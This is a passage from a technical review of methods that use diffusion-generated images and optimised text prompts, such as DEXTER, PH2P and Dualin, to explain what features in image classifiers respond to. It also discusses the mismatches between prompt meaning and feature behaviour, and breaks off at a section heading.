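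Pennisi and colleagues studied the five internal features that mattered most to each of 90 ImageNet classes, and usually optimised the prompt for the feature and the class together. They reasoned that a feature near the output often contributes to several classes, so maximising it alone might lead to an image unrelated to the class in question. The resulting images show what the feature does within one class. For a polysemantic feature, the images would probably show only one of its meanings.

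The researchers then labelled each feature as core (part of the class's object) or spurious by measuring how much of each image the object covered. They compared these labels with human ones from the Salient ImageNet dataset. Agreement was above 80% for animals and other living things when all five features of a class had the same human label. When the human labels were mixed, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. Pennisi and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the human labels. The added class term could also be a cause, because it might make the images for all five features show similar content.

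In a separate test, 100 graduate students rated how much the images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. The images averaged 3.08 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 for images made by changing pixels to increase the feature's activation. However, depending on the starting seed, the search sometimes gets stuck and produces unclear images.

*Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (Deckers, Peters and Potthast, 2023) optimises the text embedding C directly, one stage later in the chain. The method starts from the embedding of an ordinary prompt and follows the gradient of a score computed from the finished image. The scores in the paper were blurriness, sharpness and predicted attractiveness to people, but a feature's activation could be used instead. Small steps leave most of the image intact, so the method can adjust details that people find hard to put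 into words.

Larger steps can push the length of the embedding outside its usual range, which makes Stable Diffusion produce corrupted images. When the researchers continued to optimise blurriness or sharpness, artefacts appeared, and with the attractiveness score the images could eventually stop matching the original prompt. Maximising a feature this way may therefore produce a milder form of the noise that spoiled pixel-by-pixel optimisation.

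An embedding optimised with one seed generally improved the attractiveness score on 65 different seeds, although Deckers and colleagues tested this with only one prompt. In a study where eight people steered the embedding by choosing among suggested images, six preferred their result to one they had made by rewriting prompts, but this preference did not hold reliably with other seeds. An embedding that activates a feature strongly with one seed therefore needs testing with others.

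### How DEXTER chooses words

Neither kind of vector is readable. Pennisi and colleagues also tried a version of their method that selects a single token from the vocabulary, and for "bee" it returned "a picture of flower cluster". *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, extends this to several words.

DEXTER's search starts from a template with blanks. The longer version, "a picture of a … with … and …", has six blanks in all. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, would normally choose words that are likely in ordinary text. DEXTER changes its choices by placing a soft prompt, a learnable vector of 768 numbers, in front of the template. The search adjusts only this vector, which is given to BERT but not to the image generator. In a test on eight classes, the average score was 87.75 out of 100 with one vector and between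 44.50 and 73.75 with three, five or ten.

For each blank, BERT gives each of its 30,522 tokens a score. DEXTER has to pick one token and still obtain a gradient, so it uses a method called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows a distribution that makes each token's chance of being picked equal to its softmax probability. If only three words were available, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, they would fill the blank in about 63%, 23% and 14% of the updates. To compute the gradient, the method replaces the single pick with the softmax of the noisy scores, which changes smoothly.

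The chosen words can't go straight to Stable Diffusion because its CLIP text encoder has its own vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. DEXTER converts them with a matrix M that has one row for each BERT token and one column for each CLIP token. If a BERT token has a match in CLIP's vocabulary, its row has a 1 in the matching column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying M by a vector o that has a 1 for the chosen BERT token and zeros elsewhere gives o·M, which marks the same token in CLIP's vocabulary. A BERT token without a match has a row of zeros and puts a meaningless vector into the prompt, so the search comes to avoid it.

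Stable Diffusion then generates an image in four denoising steps, and the target model processes it. The activation loss is −a(x) for an internal feature and −log p for a class output. The gradient of this loss passes through the target model, the decoder, the denoising steps, the text encoder and BERT before it reaches the prefix. In early experiments, it was so weak by that point that the search was slow or failed.

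Carnemolla and colleagues solved this with a second loss that has a much shorter path. For each blank i, DEXTER records the activation loss after every trial of a word. The word with the best average so far becomes the pseudo-label yᵢ, a provisional right answer for that blank. The total loss is

L = activation loss − Σᵢ log sᵢ(yᵢ)

where sᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that BERT gives to the word yᵢ in blank i. The second term rewards the prefix for making BERT more likely to repeat words that have worked, and its gradient passes only through BERT. Using the average prevents a word from becoming the pseudo-label because of one lucky image. The search is therefore partly trial and error: the images determine which words become pseudo-labels, and the pseudo-labels supply most of the usable gradient.

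In one search for the class "patio", the pseudo-label changed from "head" to "book", "man", "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio". Starting from a deliberately wrong word, such as "lion" for the tiger class, did not lower the final scores.

When a prompt has six blanks and the target is a single feature, however, every word in the prompt receives the same activation loss. A word that contributes nothing can get a low loss if it often appears beside one that activates the feature. Averaging over many prompts reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so a word's presence in the final prompt is weak evidence that the feature responds to it. A researcher can check by deleting the words one at a time and measuring the activation again.

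The search takes about ten minutes per class. Generating 100 images from the finished prompt and a written report on the class takes about 15 seconds.

### Results for class outputs

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. They chose 15 classes whose top five internal features were all spurious according to Salient ImageNet, and 15 whose top five were all core. For each prompt, they generated 100 images and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. The table gives the average counts.

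| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.06 | 86.40 | 64.73 |
| ChatGPT description | 41.20 | 78.53 | 59.87 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.20 | 47.66 | 39.83 |
| DEXTER, one word, activation loss only | 11.13 | 36.33 | 23.73 |
| DEXTER, one word, both losses | 34.00 | 53.86 | 43.93 |
| DEXTER, several words, activation loss only | 15.53 | 8.13 | 11.83 |
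| DEXTER, several words, both losses | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |

The mean of 39.83 for DiffExplainer appears to be a small error, since the two columns average 40.43.

DEXTER beats the class name by 20 points on the spurious classes but by only 1.5 on the core classes. The class name is already close to the best prompt when a classifier recognises the object itself. But if the classifier relies on the surroundings, the generator may leave them out when given only the name, and a search can find words that add them. ChatGPT's descriptions did slightly worse than the class name, so extra detail doesn't help unless it matches what the classifier uses.

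The bottom half of the table shows how much the search depends on the second loss. Without it, several words score worse than one, presumably because the gradient is weak and filling six blanks leaves more room for error. Even with both losses, the best single word scores about 21 points below the plain class name. The class name is sometimes a phrase, such as "bulletproof vest", which a one-word search can't produce.

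The averages also hide large differences between classes. With the prompt "A picture of a howler monkey", the classifier recognised none of the images as a howler monkey. "Puck" and "balance beam" also failed every time, while "tiger" and "patio" always succeeded. Either the generator or the classifier could have caused the failures. The seed matters much less. When the researchers repeated the 100 images three times for eight classes, the counts for each class had a standard deviation of at most 2.5.

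Carnemolla and colleagues also tested prompts that combined the class name with DEXTER's findings. DEXTER collects images that the classifier assigns to the class, and a language model captions them and writes a report on what they have in common. The researchers had another language model extract a few visual cues from each report and added them to the class name. This raised the mean score from 64.73 to 81.06, higher than for DEXTER's own prompts. The score improved in 20 classes, stayed the same in seven and fell in three. For "miniskirt", adding "women wearing miniskirts" raised the count by 81, and for "rifle", a prompt that mentioned people in dark clothing lowered it from 85 to 68. The words that the search selects therefore lead to images from which a language model can write a better description than the words themselves.

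The one-word version can still be useful because its output is easy to read. Carnemolla and colleagues applied it to a classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which most birds appear in their usual habitat. They ran four searches per class, excluding words already found, and got "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. None of the eight words names a bird. A soft prompt might have produced the same backgrounds, but someone would have had to identify them from the images.

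All these scores concern class outputs. An image counts as a success if the intended class ranks above the other 999 by any margin, so the test doesn't measure how high the activation is. It also has no direct equivalent for internal features, which aren't ranked against each other to choose a label.

### Internal features: words compared with vectors

Carnemolla and colleagues also ran DEXTER on the top five internal features of the same 30 classes. They used the one-word version, which had scored only 43.93 on class outputs, and gave it 2,000 updates. They show the resulting images but report no activation values, so it is still an open question whether a word found by search activates an internal feature more strongly than a word chosen by a person.

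In a study of how the images look to people, 100 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw 15 images made by DEXTER or DiffExplainer. Beside each image was a real photograph with a heatmap over the region that the feature responds to. The workers chose what the generated image and the highlighted region had in common. The options included perceptual similarities, such as shape, colour or texture, conceptual similarities, such as meaning or context, and no similarity.

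Workers found conceptual similarities more often in DEXTER's images and perceptual similarities more often in DiffExplainer's. They answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but it came mainly from the "none" and conceptual answers, so the evidence that DiffExplainer's images have more perceptual similarities is weaker.

This pattern is expected given how the two kinds of prompt differ. A vector can take values between and beyond those of real words, so it can specify a particular mottled brown surface for which English has no name. A word produces a whole familiar object, which makes the image easier to recognise but adds parts that the feature may ignore. DiffExplainer's images often look like abstract patterns, which could explain some of the "none" answers, because people may fail to see a resemblance in an image they can't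 make sense of.

The workers judged how closely images resembled the region highlighted by a heatmap, which often covers several properties at once, so their judgments don't show that DEXTER's images are more faithful to the features. For the GoogLeNet unit that responds to dog-like fur, for example, an image of the right texture without a dog would be better, even if most people preferred the image with the dog.

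DiffExplainer's score of 39.83 comes from images generated from captions, not from the optimised vectors, so it can't show that vectors are much worse than words. Carnemolla and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the captions. The captions may have lost what the vectors encoded, the searches may have got stuck, or the original images may have activated the classes only weakly. A direct comparison would generate 100 images from each optimised vector and count them in the same way. If these images scored well, the captions' low score would be due to the conversion from vectors to words.

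### Turning images and vectors back into words

Prompt inversion starts from a finished image and looks for a prompt that would make a generator produce something similar. A researcher could use it to put a soft prompt into words by generating images from its vectors and then inverting those images.

The obvious shortcut is to replace each optimised vector with that of the nearest real word. According to Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*, optimised vectors typically lie far from all the vectors in the vocabulary. The nearest word may then have little to do with what the vector does. Their method, PH2P, takes the vocabulary into account throughout the search. For an image with latent z, it looks for the prompt S that minimises

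E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, τ(S))‖²

This is the loss used to train the generator, but here the generator stays fixed and the prompt changes. A prompt is good if it helps the generator remove noise from this image.

PH2P maintains a set of continuous vectors. At each update, it finds the word vector nearest to each one and computes the gradient at those word vectors, so the gradient always describes the effect of real words. It then uses that gradient to update the continuous vectors. Small changes can add up over many updates until a different word becomes the nearest. They would be lost if the method reset the continuous vectors to the nearest word vectors after each update.

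The gradient is weak here too, because it has to travel through the denoising network and the text encoder. Mahajan and colleagues found that the prompt affects the loss much more when the image is noisier. For an image generated from "A cabin on a snowy mountain in the style of Disney", they compared the loss for that prompt with the loss for "Two dogs playing". The two losses were almost the same up to about step 400, where the image is still fairly clear, because the network can remove a little noise without help from the text. The losses diverged only at noisier steps. PH2P therefore uses only steps from 500 upwards. This gives a stronger gradient but recovers the content of an image more than its fine detail, so PH2P would be a poor match for a feature that responds to a fine texture.

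The researchers tested PH2P on 500 images and compared it with PEZ, an earlier method that searches for words with a high CLIP similarity to the image. They generated new images from the recovered prompts and used CLIP to measure how similar these were to the originals. On photographs from the COCO dataset, PH2P scored 0.77 and PEZ scored 0.72. PH2P's score fell to 0.72 when it used all the steps, and to 0.65 with a more common optimiser.

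The recovered prompts consist of real tokens but hardly read like descriptions. A photograph of skiers gave "alps tux beautiful skiing else S after resort". The prompt for a photograph of an old car correctly includes "volkswagen", "headlights" and "museum", but also "danube" and "tycoon". Some of these odd words may help the generator, and others may be left over from the search. The text alone doesn't show which, so a hard prompt can be almost as difficult to interpret as a soft one.

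Most newer methods have a language model write the prompt instead of using gradients. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods with its own, Dualin. In Dualin, one model describes the content of the image, CLIP selects matching style terms from a fixed list, and a language model combines these into candidate prompts. Dualin keeps the candidate with the highest CLIP similarity to the image. It can also recover the starting noise. The table shows the paper's results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images generated from prompts.

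| Method | How it finds the prompt | Similarity of prompt to image | Similarity of new image to original | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Gradient of CLIP similarity | 0.218 | 0.720 | 191 s |
| PH2P | Gradient of the generator's loss | 0.238 | 0.763 | 35,293 s |
| BLIP | Captioning model | 0.269 | 0.758 | 11 s |
| VGD | Language model guided by CLIP | 0.297 | 0.806 | 16 s |
| Dualin, prompt only | Image description, style terms and language model | 0.353 | 0.807 | Under 19 s |
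| Dualin with recovered noise | The same, plus the starting noise | 0.353 | 0.928 | 19 s |

A plain caption reproduces the image about as well as PH2P does, in 11 seconds rather than almost ten hours. The language-model methods do better than both and produce readable sentences. Dualin's prompts match the images much better than VGD's as measured by CLIP, but Dualin also uses CLIP to select its prompts, which gives it an advantage on that measure. The images generated from the two methods' prompts are equally close to the originals. The further improvement to 0.928 comes entirely from the noise, which contains the layout and detail that the words leave out. Liu and colleagues conclude that a prompt alone isn't enough to reconstruct an image.

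For interpretability research, the prompt only needs to reproduce the part of the image that activates the feature. Similarity scores measure this poorly because they depend on everything in the picture. Suppose a feature responds to the upturned corners of a pagoda's roof. The prompt "a pagoda on a wooded hill" could reproduce the scene almost perfectly and score well, even if the generator drew straight eaves and the feature stayed inactive. Another prompt could omit the hill, the trees and most of the building and still activate the feature strongly. A researcher who turns a soft prompt into words this way therefore has to generate images from the new prompt, measure a(x) again, and compare it with the activation from the soft prompt's vectors.

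## Where the meaning of a prompt and the behaviour of a feature differ

The semantic gap is the mismatch between what a prompt's words mean and the set of images that raise a feature's activation. It can cause images from a prompt to activate the feature only weakly, and rewording the prompt helps only if the wording was the problem. Strong activations can also mislead, because they may come from something in the images that isn't in the prompt. The gap takes six main forms, which can be narrowed down by checking whether the images match the prompt and how strongly they activate the feature.

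| Mismatch | Do the images fit the prompt? | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is narrower than the word | Yes | Mostly low, with occasional high values |
| The feature is visual and has no ready word | Yes | Similar for prompts about very different objects |
| The feature is polysemantic | Yes | High, but some of the most activating photographs have nothing to do with the prompt |
| The generator misreads the prompt | No, although it can draw each part separately | Low or erratic |
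| The generator adds something | Yes, but they contain more than the prompt mentions | High |
| The generator doesn't know the concept | No, even if the prompt contains nothing else | Low |

One prompt can suffer from several of these problems at once, so the table only suggests where to start looking.

### When the word is too broad

The four "water" neurons that Augustin and colleagues found are in the last layer before the class outputs of an SE-ResNet, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. To find the best word for each neuron, the researchers first had CogAgent, a language model that accepts images, list the objects in the five training images that activated the neuron most. For each object, Stable Diffusion generated eight images from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the object's name. The researchers kept the object whose images activated the neuron most on average.

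For at least two neurons, the best word was "water". These neurons are numbered 494 and 798 in the paper's text but 932 and 494 in the image caption, so only 494 appears in both. Images prompted with "water" activated the neurons much less than the training photographs that activated them most. Augustin and colleagues then started from the embedding of the same prompt and adjusted the generator's inputs to raise the activation. The new images activated the neurons more strongly than any training photograph and still showed water, but a different kind for each neuron.

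Both sets of images started from the same word, so the difference between them shows how much the word left out. The comparison used only prompts with a single object name, so a more specific phrase, such as one for the particular kind of water, might still describe these neurons. Other neurons in the same network respond to things that a short phrase can describe, which suggests that a phrase would sometimes be enough. One responds to piles of reddish sand and another to larger chunks of it. Among the "leaf" neurons, the optimised images show yellow leaves on the ground for one, withered leaves for another and green leaves in bushes for a third.

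A researcher can check whether a word is too broad by looking at the photographs or optimised images that activate the feature most. If they all fit the word but also share another detail, the feature is narrower than the word, and adding that detail to the prompt should raise the average activation. For a group of similar features, it also helps to measure each one's activation on the images made for the others.

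### Features without a ready word, and features with several meanings

The images that strongly activate a narrow feature all fall under one word. Other features respond to a shape or texture that very different objects share, so their images fall under many different words. Bai and colleagues point out that the single-word labels used by older methods often fail for neurons in the middle layers of a network.

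*NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) describes neuron 0 of a ResNet-18 classifier, which responds to long diagonal lines. These lines appear in the paper's generated images for the classes "fireboat", "fountain", "suspension bridge" and "steel arch bridge". A researcher who prompted with any one of these names would probably get fairly high activations and might conclude that the neuron detects bridges or jets of water.

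Changing the object and the property separately would expose the mistake. One set of prompts could keep the diagonal lines but change the object to something such as a crane, a ship's rigging or slanting rain. Another could keep the bridge but show it from an angle that hides its cables. If the activation depends on the lines rather than the bridge, the label should describe the lines. This test works only if a phrase exists for the property. Lad and colleagues suspected that language is too coarse to describe what some V1 neurons respond to, which may partly explain the weak results for suppression in V1.

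Neuron 0 is also polysemantic. The images for Shih-Tzus, Maltese dogs, orangutans and three-toed sloths showed animal faces, while those for manhole covers, microphones, saltshakers and thimbles showed groups of round holes. The most activating photographs showed the same variety. A prompt for bridges would not reveal that the neuron responds to faces or holes.

The method that produced these images, CLIP-Illusion, doesn't use a diffusion model. It starts from random pixels and adjusts them to minimise

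−(D + ε) · (a(x) + γ · l_c)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, l_c is the classifier's output for class c before conversion to a probability, and D is the CLIP similarity between the image and a prompt with the class name. The constant ε limits the influence of CLIP, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the search pulls the image towards the class. Ju and colleagues ran the search for the 25 classes to which neuron 0 contributes most. They show 12 of the results, chosen because they match the most activating photographs, so the neuron may have other meanings among the remaining 13.

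As γ increased, the images looked more like the class, but the activation of the studied neuron fell to some extent. The formula suggests why. In this classifier, the class output is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer:

l_c = Σₖ βₖ aₖ + b

where aₖ is the activation of neuron k, βₖ is its weight for the class and b is a constant. Substituting this into a(x) + γ · l_c gives the studied neuron n a total weight of 1 + γβₙ and every other neuron k a weight of γβₖ. If γ is zero, the second bracket of the objective contains only the studied neuron. As γ increases, the search gains more and more from activating the other neurons that support the class, even if the studied neuron loses a little.

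The images still activated their neurons more strongly than photographs did, on average. The mean activation across all neurons in the layer was 30.58 after 300 updates and 36.13 after 650, compared with 25.21 for the three most activating validation photographs. Pulling an image towards a class therefore lowers the activation below what a freer search could reach, but not necessarily below that of photographs. The comparison with photographs somewhat overstates the method's success, because a search over pixels can use unnatural patterns to raise the activation.

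A text prompt probably has a similar drawback. The prompt "a suspension bridge" makes the generator draw towers, a deck and a river, although the diagonal lines alone would activate the neuron. But the prompt also produces an image that people can recognise. When eight computer-vision practitioners chose the easiest image to understand, they picked CLIP-Illusion's version 80% of the time and ordinary feature visualisation without a class less than 4% of the time. Ju and colleagues asked only about ease of understanding, so the result doesn't show which images represent the neuron best.

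To test whether a feature has several meanings, a researcher can sort the most activating photographs into groups, write prompts for each group and measure the groups separately. High activations for several groups suggest a polysemantic feature, but the groups may also share an unnoticed property. For example, a white dog's face has dark eyes and a dark nose, and a saltshaker has dark holes in a light surface, so neuron 0 might be responding to dark round spots in both. Prompts for black dots on white paper would test this. If the dots activate the neuron about as strongly as the dogs and saltshakers do, one property explains both groups, although the diagonal lines would still need a separate explanation.

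Optimised images don't solve this problem by themselves. Augustin and colleagues state that their method shows one concept per neuron and isn't meant to give a complete list.

### Prompts that the generator misreads

A description can only be tested if the generator draws what the prompt asks for. Generators often make mistakes when a prompt combines several objects and properties. For example, *FineGRAIN* (2025), a benchmark of generator failures, uses the prompt "A miniature red sheep driving a white car" to check whether each colour ends up on the right object.

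The text encoder is one possible source of the errors. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) reported that CLIP and similar models treat a caption much like an unordered collection of words. They detect the words "red", "sheep", "white" and "car", but often not which colour goes with which object. Winoground, a benchmark summarised in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), tests this with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. CLIP-style models match the captions to the images only slightly better than chance.

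Augustin and colleagues found a similar weakness when they searched for images on which CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier disagreed. CLIP classified a spoon lying on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon". They then searched a large collection of web images and found many real examples that CLIP misclassified in the same way.

However, these results come from comparing text with images, which a generator doesn't do. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), the confusion arises between text embeddings and image embeddings, not within either kind alone. Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for each token and learns during training how to use these vectors. Information about which colour belongs to which object may therefore reach the generator, but only tests on its images can show whether the generator uses it.

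Older generators did poorly on such tests. GenEval, a widely used benchmark, checks generated images with an object detector. *DraCo* (2025) lists GenEval results for Stable Diffusion XL, which drew a single object correctly 98% of the time and the right colour 85% of the time. The success rate fell to 23% when the prompt gave two objects different colours. It was 39% for the number of objects and 15% for their relative positions.

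Newer generators still have trouble with negation, which matters for writing control prompts. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven configurations, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2, on matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". An image had to contain every named object, so a generator couldn't pass by leaving out the cup. For colour, accuracy fell from 85.0% with positive prompts to 31.3% with negated ones. Of all failed statements in the benchmark, 41.5% failed because the image showed what the prompt had ruled out.

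Results for spatial relations are harder to interpret. Accuracy for "near" and "far" was 45.8% with positive prompts and 43.2% with negated ones. This small difference doesn't mean that generators understand "not near", because every pair of objects counts as either near or far, so a generator that ignored the relation could still pass about half the time. For "in front of" and "behind", negated prompts scored slightly higher than positive ones (44.0% against 41.7%). More than half of the passes for negated prompts in this category came from images where the depth was too ambiguous to call, which the benchmark counts in favour of a negated statement.

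Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tested negation on a much larger scale, with about 152,000 pairs of prompts for each of three open generators. In each pair, one prompt asked for something and the other excluded it, and both used the same seed. Other models scored how clearly the thing appeared in each image, from 0 to 1. The index of sensitivity to negation is

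R⁺ − R⁻

where R⁺ is the score with the positive prompt and R⁻ the score with the negated one. An ideal generator would score close to 1. The open generators scored no more than 0.038, and two commercial ones, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, reached about 0.09.

These values exaggerate the problem, because the index can't exceed R⁺, which averaged only about 0.64. The generators drew many concepts too weakly to give a clear result. In 8% to 19% of the pairs, depending on the generator, the excluded thing appeared clearly in both images, and in a further 9% to 25% the negation removed it only partly. The generators almost never showed the thing only when the prompt excluded it, so the word "without" tends to have too little effect rather than the opposite effect.

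It is unclear how much a better text encoder would help. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained to handle negation, the model's overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, and the two runs used different guidance weights. *SpaceVLM* (2025) reports an improvement of up to 37% from removing the excluded concept from the text embedding. But it tested only 107 prompts, and it used GALIP, a different type of generator that takes the whole prompt as a single vector. The method doesn't yet work with the separate token vectors that Stable Diffusion uses.

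A single word in the prompt can also add something unintended to the image. ImageNet lists several synonyms for some of its classes, and Ju and colleagues used the prompt "Image of a cornet, horn, trumpet, trump". Some of the resulting images showed Donald Trump's face beside the instrument. Ju and colleagues reduced the problem by masking the parts of the image that didn't activate the neuron.

Generator errors are easier to rule out than most other mismatches, because a researcher can check whether the images match the prompt before measuring any activation. Each requirement in the prompt needs its own check, such as whether the sheep is red and whether the car is white. If the images that pass activate the feature much more than those that fail, the generator caused the low average activation, not the description. If the images that pass also activate the feature weakly, the description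 is more likely to be the cause.

If a vision-language model does the checking, the wording of the question matters. Elfatairy and colleagues found that all eight models they tested agreed less with human judgements when a question contained a negation, so it is better to ask "Is the cup red?" and expect "no" than to ask "Is the cup non-red?". For the same reason, a control prompt should name an alternative, such as "a blue cup". Many generators also accept a separate negative prompt, whose embedding replaces that of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. This steers the image away from the unwanted content without relying on the generator to interpret the word "not".

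### Additions that nobody asked for

Pictures of dog sleds usually contain snow, just as pictures of lawn mowers usually contain grass, so a strong activation may come from either the sled or the snow. Checking that the picture fits the prompt doesn't show which one caused the activation, because the picture fits in either case.

Paired prompts that differ in one element can separate the possibilities. Suppose a researcher generates 50 images from each of four prompts and gets these average activations:

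| | On snow | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| With a dog sled | 8 | 2 |
| Without a dog sled | 7 | 1 |

Replacing sand with snow raises the activation by 6, with or without the sled. Adding the sled raises it by only 1. The feature therefore responds mainly to snow. If the sled on snow had scored 8 and the other three combinations about 1, the feature would need both snow and a sled. Comparing only the sled on snow with the sled on sand couldn't distinguish these cases. The prompts without a sled should just describe a snowy field and a sandy beach, since "a snowy field without a dog sled" might well produce a sled.

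Using the same seed for both prompts in a pair removes one source of variation, but Augustin and colleagues note that even a small change to the text embedding tends to affect the whole image, including the background. They limit this with Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing technique that records the cross-attention weights while generating the first image and reuses some of them for the second, which preserves much of the layout. The layout still changes sometimes, so comparing averages over many seeds is safer than comparing individual pairs.

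Augustin and colleagues also changed the background of real photographs to raise or lower a neuron's activation, using a penalty to keep the main object almost the same. Raising the activation of a neuron that matters for the class "fiddler crab" added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. For a neuron linked to "prairie chicken", the same procedure added or removed dry grass. These edits greatly changed the classifier's confidence in the animal, although they hardly altered the animal itself.

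To see where the activation came from, the researchers calculated a heatmap for each image and measured the share that lay outside the animal. This was 86% for the sand neuron and 50% for another fiddler-crab neuron that earlier researchers had linked to the animal itself. For the two prairie-chicken neurons, the shares were 82% and 44%. These figures probably overstate the role of the background, because the method could change only the background. But this restriction applied to both kinds of neuron, so the difference between them is still informative.

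A background can even be enough to make a classifier predict a class. Increasing the activation of a combination of neurons linked to "great white shark" in images of a fireboat and an alligator changed the surface of the water. The classifier then predicted a great white shark, although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

Generated images help to distinguish a feature's response to an object from its response to the surroundings only if they show the object outside its usual setting. Most sleds in web photographs are on snow, so a generator trained on those photographs will also put sleds on snow unless the prompt specifies another setting.

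The generator can also leave out something the feature needs. In a classifier of flower species, Ju and colleagues found a neuron that responds to a watermark present in the training photographs of sweet peas. The prompt "a photo of sweet peas" would probably produce flowers without a watermark, so the neuron would stay inactive. A researcher might conclude that the neuron is unrelated to the sweet-pea class, even though the classifier uses it to recognise sweet peas. Comparing the generated images with the photographs that activate the neuron most would reveal the missing watermark.

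### Concepts the generator doesn't know

Augustin and colleagues tried to edit a photograph so that a classifier would recognise a Clumber, a breed of spaniel. Stable Diffusion didn't associate the word with a dog and drew a person instead. Further optimisation towards the classifier's "Clumber" class restored the original background but didn't produce the dog. They think the text embedding of "Clumber" was too far from that of any suitable breed for a short search to reach one.

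This example concerns a class output, but an internal feature that responds to the breed would raise the same problem. Images generated from the prompt "a photograph of a Clumber" would give low activations even if the prompt described the feature perfectly. The error is easy to see if the generator draws a person, but harder to see if it draws the wrong breed of spaniel.

Real photographs of the concept can show whether the problem is the generator or the description of the feature. If photographs of Clumber spaniels activate the feature and the generated images don't, the problem is the generator. If neither does, the description is probably wrong. The same comparison could have explained why the "howler monkey" prompt in DEXTER's tests never produced an image that the classifier recognised. Where no photographs exist, a researcher can replace the name with a visual description, such as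 "a heavy white spaniel with pale orange markings". The generator may have learned all of these words even if it hasn't learned the breed.

Prompting with a word alone shows whether the generator can't draw what the word names or has only misinterpreted the full prompt. Stable Diffusion can't draw a Clumber however simple the prompt is, whereas a generator that gives a sheep the wrong colour can still draw a sheep.

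Subtler errors occur when the image generator can depict a concept only imperfectly. Augustin and colleagues mention a neuron whose images contain badly formed hands and feet, a common weakness of Stable Diffusion. If a feature depended on the exact arrangement of fingers, prompts for hands would underestimate its response, even though people would still recognise the images as hands.

### What richer descriptions and better generators can fix

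Many of these failures involve short prompts or old generators, and prompts and generators have since improved. The macaque study used paragraph-length descriptions and a recent generator, and obtained strong activations for most neurons. Describe-and-Dissect can give a polysemantic neuron several labels. When a feature responds only to some kinds of leaves, a more specific phrase such as "withered leaves" removes much of the mismatch.

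Generators have also become much better at combining objects and properties. *EPIC* (2026) describes the original GenEval benchmark as largely saturated, because the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. GenEval's automatic checks have also become less reliable. When images it had failed were rechecked with a newer model, some were judged correct. Researchers increasingly use a harder successor, GenEval2, whose prompts draw on 40 objects, 18 attributes and nine relations, according to *UniEvo-VL* (2026). Researchers can also control counts and positions without relying on the text. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) reviews methods that let the user specify boxes for the objects, though these lose some of the flexibility of a plain prompt.

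Misread prompts and unknown concepts should therefore become rarer, but richer descriptions are harder to satisfy because the generator has to get every detail right. In tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, the best score was 76.3% for prompts with one positive statement and 50.1% for prompts with two. No generator exceeded 8.4% on prompts with two positive and two negated statements. A longer prompt may describe a narrow feature more accurately and still produce fewer correct images. Checking each image and discarding the failures solves this, as long as enough images pass.

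Using a better generator does little to reduce unrequested additions, because it still has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. A more realistic generator may even reproduce an object's usual surroundings more reliably. Researchers can use longer prompts to vary the surroundings deliberately, but only in ways they have thought of.

Polysemantic features and features that no common word describes are also difficult. Several labels are better than one for a polysemantic feature, but a person or model has to notice each meaning among the activating images. If a feature responds to bridges, dogs and the round holes in saltshakers, but the photograph collection contains no saltshakers, nobody will write a prompt for the holes and even a perfect generator won't reveal them. When a property has no name, the researcher can only describe it indirectly, for example by listing objects that share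 it. A better generator would draw those objects more accurately, including the parts that the feature ignores.

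## How much a text prompt can specify

Some of the mismatches described above arise because the prompt leaves out information about the feature. Information theory can measure the missing information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of four equally likely features takes two bits, and one of 1,024 takes ten.

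### Information lost along the chain

The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. Suppose that B depends on A, and that C depends on B but has no other connection to A. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B)

A later step cannot recover information about A that an earlier step has lost. In *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation*, a tutorial on diffusion models, Noël (2026) writes that "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it".

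To apply this to prompts, let F be a feature drawn at random from some population, such as the units of one layer. If D is its description, U the prompt, C the text embedding and X the image, then

I(F; X) ≤ I(F; C) ≤ I(F; U) ≤ I(F; D)

Noël stresses that information disappears when different messages become the same message. If a researcher writes "water" for all four of the water neurons that Augustin and colleagues found, the prompts lack the two bits needed to tell the neurons apart, and a better generator can't recover them.

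A random seed can't add information about the feature either, because it has no connection to the feature. In one of Noël's examples, a channel flips a coin and attaches the result to the message. The receiver ends up with more information than the sender had, but the extra information is only about the coin. Similarly, the seed determines details of the image such as the shape of the waves and the colour of the sky.

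The inequality holds only if all information about the feature reaches the image through the prompt. A researcher who measures a(x) and keeps the best image violates this condition, because the choice of image then also depends on the feature.

### When words take longer than direct specification

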